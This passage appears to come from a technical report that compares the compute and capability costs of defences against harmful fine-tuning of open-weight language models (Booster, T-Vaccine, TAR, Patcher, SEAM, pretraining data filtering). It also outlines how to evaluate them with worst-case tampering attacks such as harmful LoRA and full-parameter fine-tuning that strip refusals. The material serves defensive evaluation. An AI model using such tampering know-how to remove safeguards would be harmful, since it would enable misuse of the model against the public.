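The test in *A Few Steps Further* needs fewer runs but more evaluation. Its 96 runs produced 2,016 saved models, and each answered 1,000 harmful prompts, for about two million answers. Testing one defence on one model, with the undefended model as a comparison, takes six runs and 126 evaluations. At the same token count and utilisation, training takes about 4 GPU-hours and evaluation about 10.

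| Task, for a 7-billion-parameter model | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Train one model with Booster | 1 | 2 |
| Search 30 settings for Booster | 30 | 56 |
| Search for the worst attack, as in TamperBench | 321 | 96 |
| Long attack with 21 measurements per run | 6 | 14 |

The estimate for the Booster search assumes 30 settings, the number Hossain and colleagues tried, at 1.86 hours each, the time given in Booster's paper. Each setting also needs a test attack, which takes about two minutes for 64 steps, plus the evaluation. Together, finding good settings and checking the result take roughly 80 times as long as training the final model.

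A developer can often stop much earlier, because one successful attack is enough to reject a defence. Harmful LoRA and harmful full-parameter fine-tuning were among the three most effective attacks in TamperBench, and searching only those two takes 80 runs and about 24 GPU-hours. The other attacks are worth running only if the defence withstands both.

### Other costs of deployment

GPU-hours don't measure the loss of general ability, which affects everyone who uses the model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports that TAR lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 points. The loss was 12.6 points when suppressing biosecurity knowledge, 11.7 for chemical security and 7.5 for cybersecurity. The version that protects refusals reduced a conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Honest users might well choose a different model, or an older one without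 the defence.

Many defence papers would miss such a loss because they measure accuracy only after fine-tuning on a customer's task. T-Vaccine did well on a sentiment task in its developers' tests, and Hossain and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy. But when Hossain and colleagues tested newer models, those trained with T-Vaccine refused harmless questions, copied example answers and stopped before reaching an answer, failures that a short task with two possible labels can't reveal.

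Each new model also needs its own searches and tests, so a company that releases a family in five sizes may need five of each. The measured costs cover only models with up to 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. Hossain and colleagues tested two larger undefended models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, and found them about as easy to tamper with as the small ones. Larger models therefore need protection just as much, but nobody has shown how much compute and memory it would take.

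Nearly all the cost comparisons use SFT as the baseline, but large developers also use reinforcement learning. Standard RLHF keeps four models in memory: the model being trained, a frozen reference copy, a model that scores answers, and a model, also being trained, that predicts those scores. With 7 billion parameters each and full-parameter training, they need 112 + 14 + 14 + 112 = 252 GB before activations. RLHF also spends much of its time generating answers. Booster's extra passes wouldn't lengthen that step, so its relative overhead could be lower than with SFT. No one appears to have measured Vaccine, Booster or RepNoise in an RLHF run.

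The easiest way to avoid this problem is to add the defence afterwards as a separate stage of SFT. *A Few Steps Further* did so with finished chat models. The SFT cost figures then apply, but the extra stage can damage abilities that the developer has already spent compute training.

### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer who hasn't yet trained the model can instead spend the budget on removing dangerous material from the pretraining data. The model then learns less of that material, so an attacker has less to recover.

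O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter first checks whether each document contains at least two terms from a list. More than 90 per cent of documents do not and are kept. A small classifier can review the rest, while a stricter version of the filter removes them all. Neither version noticeably reduced the models' other abilities.

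Running the classifier took about 0.83 per cent as many operations as training the model. Training takes 2.3 × 10²² operations by the 6N rule, or about 16,000 H100 GPU-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, so the classifier would account for about 130 GPU-hours. However, the whole filtering job occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours. The GPUs were probably idle for most of the additional GPU-hours, because the search for listed terms runs on CPUs. A developer should run that search on machines without GPUs.

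The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the material removed from their training data, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences resisted. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of the comparison because it took a lot of computation and was delicate. They admit that 10,000 steps isn't much computation, and expect the data to be the bigger obstacle for an attacker. The public dataset and test they used cost more than $200,000 to make and contain only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous information.

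Filtering seems to work better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical text as a harmless stand-in for harmful text, and compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without the medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trend in protein models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters, with larger models needing more computation to recover the lost ability.

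*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also used some of the removed documents to train the model against medical text, once every 50 pretraining steps. This adds about 2 per cent to the computation if the batches are equally large. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens to make the model predict medical text as well as the unfiltered model, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. But processing that many tokens with a model of that size takes about two minutes on an H100 at 10 per cent utilisation.

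Filtering alone lasted for just 0.10 million tokens in that experiment, compared with 300 million in Deep Ignorance. The two experiments used different models, subjects and definitions of recovery. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical articles, while O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of a field long before it learns the facts. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the Deep Ignorance models and found that the filtered model's advantage can disappear. A lack of knowledge at release therefore doesn't guarantee slow recovery.

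A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information from the prompt or a search tool. Filtering also does little about harms that need no specialised knowledge, such as phishing, harassment or scams. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, which were trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text, and found that they weren't consistently harder to fine-tune for harm. Their explanation is that models learn facts from a small number of documents but can pick up a willingness to comply from almost anywhere. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accordingly recommends filtering as one of several layers of protection.

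### A fine-tuning service with one 24 GB card

Suppose a company fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model for customers on a single RTX 4090. Its main constraint is that every job has to fit in the card's 24 GB of memory. LoRA fits with small batches or checkpointing, but full-parameter training doesn't. Any defence that has to be repeated for each job also takes time on the card away from other customers.

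However, the company controls the data, the learning rate and the number of steps, which leaves it several options:

- *Screening uploads.* With the moderation classifier described earlier, an upload that is 20 per cent harmful would still be about 2 per cent harmful after screening. But the classifier would have flagged 21 per cent of it, far above the normal 4 per cent, so the company can refuse the whole job.
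- *PTST,* the change to the safety prompt described earlier, which takes no extra computation.
- *Booster,* once, before the service opens. It needs roughly 19 GB if the card processes one example at a time. The company could also rent an 80 GB card for a few hours, since only the customers' jobs have to run on its own hardware.
- *T-Vaccine,* which just fits with eight layers.
- *Q-realign,* if the company already deploys its models in 8-bit form. It takes 40 minutes per model, so ten models a day would occupy the card for nearly seven hours.

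Booster soon takes less time than Q-realign by the break-even calculation, but this only matters if Booster protects this model. To find out, the company can align one copy of the model with SFT and another with Booster, then fine-tune both on typical customer data with 0, 2, 5 and 10 per cent harmful examples. It should use its own learning rate and the longest job it allows, and run each combination with three seeds. Screening and PTST should be on for both copies, because the company would use them anyway. With a limit of 500 steps and batches of 16, the 24 runs would take about seven GPU-hours on an H100, and longer on the company's own card.

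The company should reject Booster if its harmful score isn't clearly lower than the SFT copy's under these conditions, if customers' accuracy falls, or if the model loses more than about five points on a general knowledge test before any fine-tuning. A 560-question test like TamperBench's has a sampling error of about two points, so detecting smaller losses takes more questions. The same limits apply to T-Vaccine. It suits the card best, but its TamperBench results make it the option most likely to fail the general knowledge test.

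If every defence fails, screening and PTST remain, and the company can check each finished model before putting it into use.

### A developer releasing weights

A developer with 64 H100s who plans to release an 8-billion-parameter model has enough memory and computing time for any defence in the literature. But only an alignment-stage defence can protect the weights after release. It has to withstand every attacker, because one successful attacker can publish the altered weights for everyone else.

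Booster and T-Vaccine failed in TamperBench at this model size, and TAR damaged the model too much. The remaining options are Patcher, SEAM and, if pretraining hasn't started, filtering the pretraining data. If pretraining has started, filtering would require training the model again, which would take roughly 16,000 GPU-hours or more.

Each candidate needs both kinds of test: a search for the worst attack and a long attack with measurements along the way. The undefended model needs them too, for comparison. If each Patcher or SEAM run takes about 10 GPU-hours and the developer tries five settings of each, the total comes to about 410 GPU-hours:

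- 100 for training the ten defended models
- 288 for three searches, on the best Patcher model, the best SEAM model and the undefended one
- 22 for the long attacks on the same three models

On 64 cards, this takes between six and seven hours. The developer can easily afford to find out whether the defence works.

One attack is enough to rule out a defence if it fits a plausible attacker's budget, makes the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one, and leaves the model's general ability within 10 per cent of where it started. A delay alone isn't worth much. Suppose the defence raises the number of steps an attacker needs from 500 to 2,000. With batches of 16 and 300 tokens per example, the extra 1,500 steps take less than one H100 GPU-hour, and only the first attacker has to run them. The developer should also reject a defence that lowers general ability by several points, because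 that affects every user.

On current evidence, Patcher and SEAM would probably fail the first of these conditions, though no outside group has published such a test of either. When deciding whether to release the model, the developer should therefore assume that somebody will remove its refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for assessing open-weight models after malicious fine-tuning. To do this, the developer fine-tunes the undefended model to comply with every request and measures what it can do. If the resulting model is too dangerous to publish, no defence measured so far is strong enough to justify the release. Filtering the pretraining data might justify it, if the danger lies in specialised knowledge and the developer is willing to pretrain again.
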